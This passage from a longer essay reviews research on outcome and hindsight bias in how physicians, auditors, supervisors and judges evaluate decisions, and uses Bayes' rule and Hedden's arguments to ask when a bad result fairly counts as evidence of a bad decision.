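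Invented errors are also easier to correct than overlooked ones. A second reviewer can check an invented error against the record because the first reviewer wrote it down, but has no written claim to check when an error was overlooked.

### Supervisors' feedback to trainees

In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues had reviewers write in their own words, which is closer to writing a critique than ticking items on a list. The participants were 62 physicians, nearly all of them general practitioners, who supervised residents (physicians in specialist training) at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. They averaged 19.5 years as specialists and 7.9 as supervisors, and the center trains its supervisors in giving feedback. The experiment took place during a seminar in June 2023, and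 the supervisors learned its purpose only afterward.

Each supervisor read six cases in random order. Every case had two plausible diagnoses, and the resident acted on one without considering or testing for the other. In one case, a resident assumed that a patient who was short of breath had pneumonia and prescribed antibiotics. The alternative was a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In one version the patient recovered on the antibiotics, and in the other the patient got worse because of an undiagnosed embolism. Each supervisor saw only one ending per case, good for three cases and bad for the other three.

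The supervisors scored the resident from 1 to 10, wrote down what had gone well and what the resident could improve, and then scored the resident again without looking back at the first score. Two senior staff members divided the written comments into idea units, the smallest pieces of text that express a separate idea, then counted the units and sorted them by type.

| | Bad ending | Good ending |
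|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 10 | 5.25 | 6.26 |
| Negative points per case | 2.35 | 1.80 |
| Positive points per case | 2.28 | 2.31 |

Dutch schools and universities set the pass mark at 6, so the average resident passed if the patient recovered and failed if the patient did not. The supervisors wrote 31% more criticism when the patient did badly, but the same amount of praise. Residents therefore received about as much criticism as praise when the patient did badly, and noticeably more praise than criticism when the patient recovered.

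Writing the feedback did not change the gap in scores between good and bad endings (*P* = 0.95 for a difference), even though every supervisor had to describe both the strengths and the weaknesses of the resident's reasoning. The supervisors probably remembered their first scores, which would have made them reluctant to give different ones. Still, this result does not support the hope that reviewers will correct themselves once they have to explain their verdicts.

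About 97% of the feedback points concerned process rather than outcome (98% after bad outcomes and 96% after good ones). The coders classed a comment as process-related if it dealt with the steps the resident took, and as outcome-related if it addressed the result of the case or clearly focused on it. Because 99% of the negative points concerned process, deleting every sentence that mentions what happened to the patient would barely narrow the gap in criticisms, leaving roughly 2.33 after a bad outcome and 1.78 after a good one.

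The 97% figure is imprecise, because the two coders agreed only moderately on which points concerned the outcome when both read the same ten supervisors' feedback (kappa 0.52, confidence interval 0.21 to 0.83). But even if one in ten criticisms after a bad ending had really been about the outcome, and none after a good ending, removing them would still leave about 2.1 criticisms after a bad ending and 1.8 after a good one. The process category is also broad. A supervisor who knows about the embolism might write that the resident should have asked about calf pain, and this would count as a comment on process even if the supervisor thought of it only because of the embolism.

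The supervisors softened about half of their negative feedback and about 15% of their positive feedback with phrases such as "I think" or "could have". They did so equally often however the case ended, so tone would not reveal the effect either. A resident or researcher who reads such a critique has no obvious way to tell which criticisms the supervisor would have made without knowing the outcome.

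Supervisors may have been too lenient after good endings, rather than too harsh after bad ones. The resident with the pneumonia patient never considered an embolism in either version, which was fair to criticize in both, but supervisors who knew the patient had recovered may have let it pass. If so, 5.25 was closer to the right score than 6.26, and supervisors who read the good ending were too easy on a resident who needed correcting. Van Sassen and colleagues did not report how often supervisors mentioned the neglected diagnosis under each ending, which would have helped to separate overlooked errors from invented ones. They also had no group of supervisors who read the cases without an ending, so it is unclear which ending distorted the feedback more.

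### Which facts seem to matter

Knowing how a case ended can change criticism that never mentions the ending, probably because it changes which facts the critic thinks important. It did this for Fischhoff's students when they rated the sentence about the British officers. A critic who knows about the embolism notices the shortness of breath and the missing test, while one who knows about the recovery may give more weight to the fever and the prompt treatment. Both can then write an accurate account of the resident's reasoning without mentioning the outcome.

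The evidence that professionals do this is weaker than the evidence about students. *The Effects Of Hindsight Bias On Experienced And Inexperienced Auditors' Relevance Ratings* (Anderson, 2014) tested it on 114 auditors from large international firms. Auditors have to judge whether a client is a going concern, meaning that it can stay in business for the next year. The auditors in the study read about a troubled chemical manufacturer. A third were then told that it had gone bankrupt, a third were told that it had survived, and the rest were not told the outcome. Those who knew the outcome were instructed to ignore it. All of them estimated the company's chance of survival as it stood at the time of the audit, then rated from 0 to 6 how much each of ten facts had mattered to that estimate. Five facts were adverse, such as a likely strike and the probable loss of a major customer, and five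 were mitigating, such as competitive technology and suppliers who still offered credit.

| What the auditors learned | Estimated chance of survival | Relevance of adverse facts | Relevance of mitigating facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company failed | 54% | 4.44 | 3.39 | 1.05 |
| Nothing | 61% | 4.30 | 3.67 | 0.63 |
| Company survived | 67% | 4.28 | 3.63 | 0.65 |

Auditors who knew of the bankruptcy rated adverse facts as more relevant than mitigating ones by a wider margin than auditors who did not know of it. Two-thirds of the difference came from lower ratings for the mitigating facts, and ratings for the adverse facts alone were not significantly higher. If this holds for written reviews, a critic who knows of a failure would mostly overlook the reasons the decision had looked sensible, and would find few new reasons against it. The critique could then be unfair even if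 every statement in it were true, because it would omit the decision maker's best arguments.

But the result is fragile. The difference between the first two groups is significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.047), and the comparison across all three groups is not significant (*p* = 0.169). Anderson also mentions two earlier studies of auditors that found no such effect on relevance. News of the company's survival did not change the relevance ratings, and experienced auditors behaved much like beginners. Anderson attributes the weak effect to training and incentives. Professional standards require auditors to look for adverse facts first, and an auditor who misses a coming bankruptcy risks a lawsuit, while one who raises a false alarm usually risks only losing the client. Auditors may therefore already give adverse facts so much weight that news of a bankruptcy adds little.

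Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, observed how doctors' discussions of a psychiatric case changed when they learned how it ended. They gave groups of doctors in England and Wales a case based on a published investigation into a homicide by a patient. The groups first discussed the risks without knowing the ending. Halfway through, the facilitators disclosed one of three endings (the patient had died by suicide, the patient had killed someone, or nothing had happened), and the discussion continued.

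Before they heard the outcome, the groups told of a homicide had discussed the danger to the patient as well as to others, and had wanted more information. Afterward they picked out passages in the case letter about risk to others that they had given less attention before. Groups told of a suicide said they had been too sensitive to the risk to others, and groups told of no incident thought much better of the original treatment plan. In each case the doctors built a story that led to the outcome they had heard. *A qualitative study examining mental health clinicians’ risk-related opinions* (2026), apparently the full report of the same project, covers ten groups and 31 participants and calls this "making meaning after the fact".

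Learning the outcome did not change the focus-group doctors' minds about how they would have managed the patient, though they became less sure when the outcome surprised them. This fits the survey of Iowa physicians, whose views on whether a patient needed a referral barely depended on what happened to the patient. But the outcome did change how the doctors in the focus groups gave their account of the case, and a critique consists largely of such an account.

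The groups were small, and no group continued its discussion without learning the outcome. People who have just heard about a killing will naturally talk about violence, and some might have returned to the neglected passages anyway in the second half of a long discussion. The study is useful mainly because it shows the same doctors reading the same letter differently before and after they learned the outcome, which experiments with separate groups cannot do.

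### The value of criticism after a bad ending

Van Sassen and colleagues see some value in the extra criticism. They argue that knowing the outcome helps supervisors give specific feedback about process, and that residents learn more from this than from remarks like "good job". For this reason they think it undesirable, as well as impractical, to hide the outcome until supervisors have written their feedback. They would rather separate the score from the written comments and put more weight on the comments.

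Their results support only part of this argument. The ending had no significant effect on the proportion of points that were specific (*P* = 0.41). Criticism was specific much more often than praise (88% against 44%), and this held for both endings. Supervisors who knew of a bad ending wrote more specific points only because they wrote more criticism. At 88%, that comes to about 2.1 specific criticisms per case after a bad ending and 1.6 after a good one, a difference of about one for every two cases. The share of points about process rose from 96% after good endings to 98% after bad ones, but van Sassen and colleagues doubt that so small a difference matters in practice.

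The additional criticism helps residents only if it is right, and nobody checked whether it was. Residents would benefit from hearing that they should have considered an embolism, if that was true. But if the supervisors were objecting to reasonable choices, specific criticism would do more harm than a vague complaint, because a resident can more easily act on an instruction to order a scan. The experiment did not follow residents to see what they learned. Van Sassen and colleagues acknowledge that more criticism, together with a lower score, may also make residents anxious and so hinder their learning.

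The argument against hiding the ending has another gap, because all the supervisors knew how each case had ended and the experiment compared only bad endings with good ones. Supervisors who did not know the ending might have written as many specific criticisms as those who knew of a bad one, since they too could have found the neglected diagnosis. In that case, residents would lose nothing if the ending were hidden, and those whose patients happened to recover would get the criticism they had been missing.

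## How auditors are judged by what their checks find

Supervisors in audit firms rate their staff's decisions after learning how they turned out, and those ratings affect pay and promotion. An auditor checks a company's financial statements for misstatements, figures that are wrong because of error or fraud. When two pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor has to decide whether to investigate. Investigating takes hours the budget may not allow for and can annoy the client, and most inconsistencies turn out to have an innocent explanation. Professional skepticism is accountants' term for a questioning attitude and the willingness to act on it.

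Whether an auditor should investigate depends on how suspicious the evidence looks beforehand. If two auditors decide to investigate based on the same evidence and only one finds a misstatement, supervisors who rated only decision quality would rate them equally.

### Ratings of the same investigation

Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* on 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, at one international firm. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 89 seniors from two of the eight largest firms, in a paper with the same main title. Regulators kept pressing for more skepticism between the two studies, so better training might have removed the effect.

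In the replication, the seniors read about Sam, a junior member of their team. Sam notices that revenue at a client's sporting goods division grew by about 7% while its workforce and production space each shrank by about 20%. Sam investigates, goes well over budget, and discovers that the division has moved some operations overseas. In one version, the move explains the inconsistency and the revenue figure is correct. In the other, the overseas operation has been recording revenue too early, which is a significant misstatement. The seniors rated Sam's overall performance on a scale from −5 (below expectations) through 0 (met expectations) to +5 (above expectations).

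| | No misstatement found | Misstatement found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 experiment | 1.69 | 3.18 | 1.49 |
| 2019 replication | 1.65 | 3.26 | 1.61 |

The 2016 figures come from the version of that experiment in which the junior kept the supervisor informed, because the replication used only that one. The replication's gap is about 0.97 standard deviations, close to the 1.10 that Aiyer and colleagues found for a physician's decision to operate.

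Both papers conclude that supervisors "penalize" auditors who find nothing, but the average rating of those auditors was still above "met expectations". In *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, Schaefer and Brazel explain that "penalize" means "evaluated significantly lower". Small differences in ratings can still decide who gets a raise or a promotion, because firms combine an auditor's evaluations for the year and rank the auditor against colleagues with similar experience (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2021, *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*).

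The gap is an outcome effect, but some of it may not be outcome bias. The seniors rated Sam's overall performance, and they could reasonably count the discovery of a misstatement as a contribution to the audit. They may also have taken it as a sign that Sam investigated competently, since a careless auditor could have missed the problem. The researchers hold supervisors to a stricter standard, which is to judge auditors by what the evidence suggested they might find.

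### Attempts to remove the effect

The researchers thought that supervisors might forget, or never learn, why the junior auditor had investigated, in which case explaining the reason should help. In the 2016 experiment, Brazel and colleagues varied how much the junior consulted the supervisor during the investigation. Consultation raised the junior's ratings but did not remove the outcome effect. According to Schaefer and Brazel, the effect remained even when the evaluators had approved the extra work. Strong support from the client's audit committee did not help either, although it should protect auditors from the costs of an investigation.

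In the replication, Brazel and colleagues tried adding an explanation to the budget file, where supervisors see how many hours each task took. Half the seniors read a file that described the inconsistency, cited the auditing standards that called for a response, and listed the extra tests; the other half read a file without this explanation. When Sam found nothing, the average rating was 1.67 with the explanation and 1.63 without it. When Sam found a misstatement, it was 3.35 with the explanation and 3.17 without. The gap between the two outcomes was slightly larger with the explanation, but the difference was far from significant.

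The two files may have been too similar for a good test. Seventeen of the 89 seniors later misremembered whether they had seen a detailed explanation, and 13 of them claimed to have seen one when they had not. Even the shorter file came with a one-sentence explanation that Sam's additional procedures had caused the overrun. But excluding the seniors who misremembered did not change the conclusions, and the researchers report that they failed to reduce the effect in any of three studies.

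They also asked the seniors about Sam's extra hours. Seniors who read that Sam found nothing saw less benefit in the hours and were more likely to regard them as "lost time" than as a "normal cost" of an audit. Those who regarded them as lost time gave lower ratings. This fits accounting researcher Marlys Lipe's model, in which the result affects the perceived benefit of the work, which affects how the supervisor sees its cost and therefore rates the auditor. In *The effect of audit outcomes on evaluators' perceptions*, Jones and Chen (2005) had found only partial support for the model. In the replication, seniors who read the explanation were somewhat more likely to see a fruitless investigation as a normal cost (one-tailed *p* = 0.058), but they rated Sam almost the same. Supervisors can apparently accept that such costs are normal and still prefer the auditor who found something.

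### Credit for finding a misstatement

In the replication, every senior rated an auditor who had investigated, so it can't show whether investigating and finding nothing earns a lower rating than ignoring the inconsistency. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues ran two experiments with practicing auditors to separate the effects of deciding to investigate, finding a misstatement and going over budget. Auditors who discovered a misstatement again got higher ratings. But in their analysis, supervisors gave extra credit for the discovery and did not mark anyone down for finding nothing, or for going over budget without a finding. They concluded that auditors benefit from investigating. This evidence is less settled than the replicated gap, since Stefaniak, one of the four researchers, listed the paper as still under first-round review at a journal in August 2023.

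The distinction matters to an auditor who is deciding whether to investigate. Suppose the chance of finding a misstatement is $p$. With the averages from the 2019 replication, the auditor's expected rating after investigating is

$$3.26p + 1.65(1-p) = 1.65 + 1.61p.$$

If an auditor who ignored the inconsistency would be rated 2.0, investigating would raise the expected rating only if the chance of finding a misstatement were above about 22%. If the auditor would be rated only 1.5 for ignoring it, investigating would raise the expected rating however small the chance. Marshall and colleagues' results suggest that auditors are closer to the second situation, in which supervisors give higher ratings to auditors who happen to find a misstatement but still give all auditors a reason to investigate.

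The chance that a check will find a misstatement is often small. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer cite a study of 160 samples from 51 audits in which nearly 60% contained no misstatement. About a quarter of the auditors in their own experiment had never detected a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. Accounts with an obvious inconsistency are presumably wrong more often, but an auditor who investigates regularly should still expect many fruitless searches.

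### How auditors respond to rewards

Supervisors judge auditors partly by results, and Brazel and colleagues found in 2016 that auditors expect this. An obvious remedy is to reward "costly skepticism", the researchers' term for a reasonable investigation that takes time or damages goodwill and finds no misstatement.

Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this on 112 audit seniors. The seniors imagined that earlier in an audit they had investigated changes in a client's depreciation figures, found nothing, gone over budget and irritated the client. Their manager then rated this work either "met expectations" or "exceeded expectations", and only the second counted as a reward. Next they reviewed one of the client's divisions, where sales had risen by 9% while measures such as the number of customers and employees had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%. The seniors decided whether the sales account needed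 more work and listed what they would discuss with their manager. The working-paper version gives these results for the 110 seniors in the main analysis.

| Fall in customers, employees etc. | Would investigate: no reward | Would investigate: reward | Would tell manager: no reward | Would tell manager: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 45% | 31% | 44% |
| 21% | 50% | 53% | 36% | 50% |
| 41% | 70% | 44% | 79% | 53% |

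Only the seniors who had received no reward became more willing to investigate as the evidence got worse. When the measures fell by 41%, the rewarded seniors rated the inconsistency at 7.2 out of 10 and the others rated it at 7.9, so the rewarded seniors mostly noticed the problem but chose not to act on it.

In the working paper, 47% of rewarded audit seniors and 53% of the others would have investigated, not a significant difference. Rewarded seniors were less willing to investigate only when the warning was severe. That comparison involves groups of 18 and 20 people, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors*, a press release from Brazel's university, NC State, overstates the result by saying that rewarded auditors were less likely to act on red flags.

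The researchers suggest that a reward for finding nothing is so unusual that auditors treat it as luck and decide to quit while they are ahead. Rewarded seniors thought that continuing to get such evaluations would put them near the top of their class (8.65 out of 10, against 4.90 for "met expectations"). In the statistical model, seniors who ranked themselves higher were less likely to investigate. They also expected the manager to rate their next piece of work lower than they would rate it themselves. But the reward almost determined how seniors ranked themselves, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of feeling ahead from other effects of the reward.

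Two later experiments tested whether auditors learn this reaction at work. In the first, NC State reports, 36 practicing auditors reacted as before, but 52 graduate accounting students became more likely to follow up a red flag after a reward. Brazel takes this to mean that practicing auditors have learned to expect no reward for such work. In the second, half of the 71 accounting students read that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism, which produced a larger increase in investigations. No practicing auditors took part, so it is less clear that consistent support would change auditors who have already learned to be cautious. The 112 seniors provide some indirect evidence that it might. Among those who got no reward in the experiment, seniors who said their real managers would reward costly skepticism reported more motivation to be skeptical (8.53 out of 10, against 6.83).

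In a survey of which supervisors reward skepticism, 127 supervisors each rated a junior auditor who had investigated a red flag and found nothing. NC State's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors* reports that three of 19 characteristics were strongly associated with higher ratings: an ability to suspend judgment, experience of a workplace that encouraged consultation, and having been rewarded for skepticism oneself. With 19 characteristics, about one would reach the usual level of significance by chance. The working paper, which appears to describe the same survey, found no association between ratings and either past rewards or a general tendency to be skeptical. A more dependable finding, reported in both the working paper and the published article's abstract, is that supervisors gave higher ratings if they expected their own boss, the audit partner,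 to approve of the junior's work. This suggests that supervisors who judge by results may be passing on a standard set by their superiors.

### Judges who assess an audit

People outside the firm usually judge an audit after the client has failed and its investors have sued. *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations* (2006), a review of experiments on auditors' legal liability, describes the outcome effect in this setting as robust. The juror studies have limited relevance to Taiwan, where professional judges decide both liability and damages. Many of these judges enter the profession by examination soon after university, and critics complain about their inexperience.

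In *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges' Evaluation of Audit Quality*, Duh and Lin (2010) gave 42 Taiwanese judges a case about a maker of electronic toys. As in Anderson's study of auditors, the company faced a possible strike and the loss of its largest customer, but also had some strengths. Its auditors decided that it could stay in business and approved its accounts without a warning. All the judges rated the quality of the audit from 1 to 7, but half were first told that the company had gone bankrupt the following year.

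Judges who knew of the bankruptcy rated the audit 2.91 on average, compared with 3.74 among those who did not. The difference is significant on one standard test (*p* = 0.044) but not on another that makes fewer assumptions (*p* = 0.082). The judges who knew of the bankruptcy also read that investors had sued and accused the auditors of wrongly approving the accounts, so the accusation may account for some of the difference.

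Duh and Lin then divided the judges at the median experience of about eight and a half years.

| | Not told of bankruptcy | Told of bankruptcy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced judges | 4.36 | 2.90 | 1.46 |
| More experienced judges | 3.05 | 2.91 | 0.14 |

They concluded that experience reduces the bias. A regression that used each judge's exact years of experience, and allowed for how much the judge trusted audit reports in general, estimated the change in rating caused by the bankruptcy as

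$$-3.19 + 0.265 \times \text{years of experience}.$$

The drop is about 1.9 points for a judge with five years on the bench and almost zero for one with 12 years.

Experienced judges and beginners gave the auditors of a bankrupt company about the same rating, 2.9. The groups differed only when they did not know the outcome, because experienced judges already gave the audit a low rating. In the regression, each additional year of experience lowered the rating by 0.256 points among judges who did not know of the bankruptcy and hardly changed it among those who did. Experienced judges may have learned to spot weak audits. Or they may have seen so many lawsuits over failed companies that they assumed this one had failed too, in which case being told of the bankruptcy had no effect on them. With only 10 or 11 judges in each cell of the table, chance could also explain much of the pattern.

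By contrast, seniority made no difference among Banham-Hall and Stevens's British clinicians. The auditors in the 2019 replication were more experienced than those in the 2016 study, averaging 3.9 years and eight staff evaluations against 2.8 years and three evaluations. The gap in their ratings was no smaller, but a difference of about a year is a weak test. Wider reviews of hindsight bias also conflict. Duh and Lin cite a 1991 review of 128 studies, which found less bias among people familiar with the subject, and a 2004 review of 252 experiments, which found experts as biased as everyone else. They suspect that the second review found no difference because it counted all non-students as experts. A better test of experience would compare senior and junior reviewers who rate a case alike before they learn how it ended.

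## When a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision

Careless decisions fail more often than careful ones. A reviewer who reads a short file and learns that the patient died therefore has some reason to suspect carelessness, even if nothing in the file points to it. This is the main objection to treating every outcome effect as a bias. If the objection is right, some of the harsh ratings that physicians, supervisors and judges gave after bad outcomes were reasonable. To tell how much of an outcome effect is bias, we need to know how much the outcome should have changed the ratings.

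### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change an opinion. Let $N$ stand for a negligent decision, $C$ for a careful one and $B$ for a bad result. The probability of negligence after a bad result is

$$P(N \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid N)\,P(N)}{P(B \mid N)\,P(N) + P(B \mid C)\,P(C)}.$$

Suppose 10% of decisions of some kind are negligent, and a bad result follows 30% of negligent decisions and 10% of careful ones. Of 1,000 decisions, 100 are negligent, and 30 of those end badly. Of the 900 careful decisions, 90 also end badly. So 30 of the 120 bad results, or 25%, followed negligent decisions.

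A reviewer who thought there was a 10% chance of negligence should raise that to 25% on learning of the bad result. A reviewer who raises it to 50% shows outcome bias, and one who raises it only to 15% shows reverse outcome bias. Researchers who only compared ratings after good and bad outcomes would find an outcome effect in both reviewers, and might count both as prejudiced against the decision maker.

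The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of negligence after the result equal the odds before the result times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the result is after negligence as after care. Here the ratio is 3, so odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25% again.

A good result should change the reviewer's mind much less. Of the 880 decisions that end well, 70 are negligent, so the probability of negligence falls only from 10% to 8%. A fair reviewer would become 15 percentage points more suspicious after a bad result and two points less suspicious after a good one. If experimenters find that people blame failures more than they credit successes, that alone does not show bias.

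### When the outcome adds nothing

Baron and Hershey distinguished what only the decision maker knew ("actor information"), what only the reviewer knows, including the outcome, and what both know. The outcome can fairly affect a rating only as a clue to actor information. They discussed an experiment by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses judged other nurses' mistakes, such as leaving a bed railing down. Readers who learn that the patient fell might reasonably infer that she was restless or confused, which the nurse at the bedside could have seen. If the description had covered everything the nurse could see, readers could have learned nothing more about the nurse's decision from the fall and should have ignored it.

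Let $I$ stand for everything that bears on decision quality. For a reviewer who has all of it and understands what it implies,

$$P(N \mid I, B) = P(N \mid I),$$

and the rating should stay where it was. The bypass operation in Baron and Hershey's own experiments, with its stated 8% risk of death, comes close to this condition.

In a pilot for Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment, participants cited surgical skill to defend using the outcome to predict the physician's competence, so the researchers added a statement that someone else performed the operation. They also conceded that readers might not believe what they were told about the physician's information, but they regarded a judgment based on such disbelief as biased unless the reader had a good reason for doubting the information.

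The vignettes in the medical experiments meet the condition less well, because their readers worked from short summaries and didn't know that the endings were random. Real case files leave out even more. A physician may have noticed the patient's color or manner without recording it, and someone who expects a complaint may write the record defensively. Baron and Hershey thought outcomes were especially useful as evidence when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. Learning the outcome therefore probably justifies a larger change in a rating in real reviews than in a well-designed vignette study.

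Reviewers of real files can also count the outcome twice. Suppose a reviewer who sees only failures has learned from experience that 25% of them involve negligence. That figure already accounts for the bad result. If the reviewer treats the bad result in the next file as fresh evidence and triples the odds, the estimate rises to 50%, twice what it should be.

The severity of an injury needs a separate likelihood ratio from the fact that an injury occurred. Every patient in the Closed Claims Project has an injury, so a permanent injury should make its reviewers suspect negligence more than a temporary one only if permanent injuries make up a larger share of injuries under negligent care than under adequate care. That may well be true of some complications and false of others.

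### The dispute over judging by outcomes

Hershey and Baron (1992) criticized other researchers' work on these grounds in *Judgment by outcomes*. In a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) says they argued that the research had failed to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. They had already raised this objection in their 1988 paper, against a study by Zakay in which managers counted good outcomes among their criteria for evaluating other managers' decisions. That criterion is sensible if the managers who made the decisions knew things that their evaluators didn't.

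Lipshitz replied that this criticism rests on a probabilistic version of a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. An example of the ordinary fallacy is concluding that it rained because rain wets the street and the street is wet. The corresponding argument about decisions is that a decision was probably careless because careless decisions tend to end badly and this one did.

The charge is correct against that conclusion, but not against the weaker one that a bad result should raise the reviewer's suspicion. In the example with 1,000 decisions, a bad result makes negligence more likely, yet 75% of the decisions that ended badly were careful. The weaker conclusion requires only a likelihood ratio above 1, and it is enough to show that an outcome effect may be reasonable.

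It is sometimes fair to conclude from a bad result that the decision was probably bad. Baron and Hershey wrote in 1988 that someone who knows only the outcome can reasonably start from the hypothesis that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident resulted from bad decisions. Suppose careful launches fail once in 1,000 attempts and careless ones once in 20. The likelihood ratio is 50, so carelessness is the more likely explanation for a failure if more than about 2% of launches are careless. If the ratio were 3, more than 25% would have to be careless. A reviewer who infers a bad decision from a bad outcome therefore needs to know how often careful people fail.

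Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge decisions by their outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias. The experiments on auditors support him. A junior auditor who expects a lower rating if an investigation finds nothing has a reason not to investigate, whether or not the supervisor's rating would be justified.

### Outcome bias and its reverse in judgments of negligence

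In *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, Peecher and Piercey (2008) compared each person's judgment of auditor negligence after a bad audit outcome with the judgment Bayes' rule required, given that person's own prior beliefs. This avoids having to establish how often auditors are really negligent, which nobody knows.

Their prediction came partly from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. The theory holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A curve with this shape is

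$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

where $p$ is the correct probability and $w(p)$ the weight a person gives it. With $\gamma = 0.61$, the curve turns 10% into 19% and 80% into 61%, and leaves a probability of about 34% unchanged.

Peecher and Piercey therefore expected people to judge auditors too harshly when the Bayesian probability of negligence, calculated from those people's own estimates, was low, and too leniently when it was high. They found evidence of both errors, in detailed cases and in abstract problems. *Judging Auditor Negligence* (Grenier, Peecher and Piercey, 2007) puts the switch from harshness to leniency at a Bayesian probability of 40%.

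A juror can show a large outcome effect and still be too lenient. Suppose a juror thinks negligence is 40% likely before learning the outcome, and believes the outcome is six times as likely after a negligent audit as after a careful one. By Bayes' rule, the juror should now think negligence is 80% likely. If the juror follows the curve above and answers 61%, the outcome has raised the estimate by 21 points when it should have raised it by 40.

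The 40% crossover matters in court because it lies below the usual standard of proof in civil cases, which is that a claim must be more likely true than not. Jurors tend to overestimate the chance of negligence when it is below 40%, a range that Grenier and colleagues say would include frivolous lawsuits, and to underestimate it when it is above 50%, where the auditor should lose. On the illustrative curve, a juror whose own beliefs imply a 60% chance of negligence would put it at 47% and might find the auditor not liable.

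Peecher and Piercey's benchmark tests whether people are consistent, not whether they are right. A juror who starts out convinced that most auditors are negligent could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be unfair. Random error could also explain some of the same pattern without prospect theory. When the correct answer is 5%, people have far more room to err upward than downward, and at 95% the reverse is true, so careless answers land closer to the middle on average.

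The pattern also appeared in foresight, so outcome knowledge can't be its only cause. Anderson (2011), in *The Effects Of Hindsight Bias On Auditors’ Confidence In Going-Concern Judgments*, also reports that people's judgments were objectively better in hindsight than in foresight when the Bayesian probability of negligence was relatively high. One possible explanation is that knowing the outcome raises estimates across the whole range, which makes overestimates of small probabilities worse and underestimates of large ones better.

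If so, simply weakening the influence of the outcome would help some defendants who deserve it and others who don't. Grenier and colleagues found that most of the corrections that researchers had proposed reduced outcome bias when negligence was unlikely but worsened reverse outcome bias when it was likely. In *The outcome effect*, a review of accounting research, Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) describe a more suitable aim, which is for evaluators to use the relevant information in an outcome and disregard the rest.

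### Hedden's defense of hindsight

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden extends the objection from ratings to probabilities. He argues that people who learn that something happened should often become more confident that the earlier evidence pointed to it. Hedden calls any such increase hindsight bias, although psychologists usually use the term only for overestimates. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an online essay that generalizes his argument, uses the more neutral term "hindsight shift".

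Hedden first argues that a bad result can help a reviewer infer what the evidence they haven't seen showed. In one experiment he discusses, mock jurors judged a railroad after a derailment. They had expert testimony on the possible causes, a federal safety board's declaration that the track was hazardous, and the company's appeal against it. But a longtime railroad employee would know much that no briefing could convey. Since evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, the derailment makes it more likely that this unseen evidence pointed to danger. This is Baron and Hershey's point about actor information, applied to estimates of risk.

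Hedden's second argument applies even to a reviewer who has seen all the evidence. People are often unsure how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion. Hedden imagines someone analyzing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, the analyst should become more confident that the first version is correct.

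The same reasoning applies to the man sent home with chest pain. Suppose a reviewer has the whole file but thinks the findings are equally likely to imply a heart-attack risk of 1 in 200 (0.5%) or 1 in 20 (5%). The reviewer's estimate is the average, 2.75%. A heart attack is ten times as likely if the higher figure is correct, so after one happens the reviewer should be 91% confident in that figure, and the estimate rises to 4.6%. A reviewer could therefore move most of the way to the higher figure without making any mistake.

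*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* states the general condition. Let $X$ be the probability that the earlier evidence supported, about which the reviewer is unsure, and let $1_e$ equal 1 if the event $e$ happened and 0 if it did not. From the definitions of expectation and covariance,

$$E(X \mid e) - E(X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, 1_e)}{P(e)}.$$

The estimate should rise whenever $X$ and the event are positively correlated, meaning the reviewer thinks the evidence gave some indication of what would happen. The essay applies this to people's estimates of their own earlier opinions, but the algebra is the same for a reviewer's estimate of what a file supported.

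If the reviewer knows $X$ exactly, the covariance is zero and no shift is warranted. Hedden's argument therefore does not support people who know that an operation carries an 8% risk and still rate the decision lower because the patient died. The essay cites experimental evidence that clear objective probabilities reduce or eliminate hindsight bias.

Hedden considers the objection that an ideally rational person would never be unsure what the evidence supports. He answers with a case in which a perfect reasoner proves a theorem, then learns that her coffee contained a drug that causes 99% of people to make subtle logical errors. He thinks she should doubt her proof, even though it is correct. He admits that this case doesn't settle the matter, but adds that even if such uncertainty is a failing, a hindsight shift is still the right response to it. That answer is enough for reviewers of real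 cases, because none of them is a perfect reasoner.

### Replies to Hedden

Hedden concedes that people may shift too far, and we can use the equation to check how much uncertainty would justify a given shift. Reading that the British had won raised Fischhoff's students' average estimate of the chance of a British victory from 33.8% to 57.2%. If we treat these averages as one reader's estimates, the shift is justified for someone who thought the passage was equally likely to support a 6% chance or a 62% chance. A student could reasonably be that unsure after reading a short passage about an obscure war.

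The Dutch physicians are harder to excuse in the same way. Their average estimate of the risk to the patient with abdominal pain rose from 14.9% to 32.4% after a bad outcome. For uncertainty about the findings alone to justify this rise, a physician would have to think the findings were about equally likely to imply no risk at all or a risk of about 32%. Physicians who regularly see abdominal pain should know more than that. Hidden information could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

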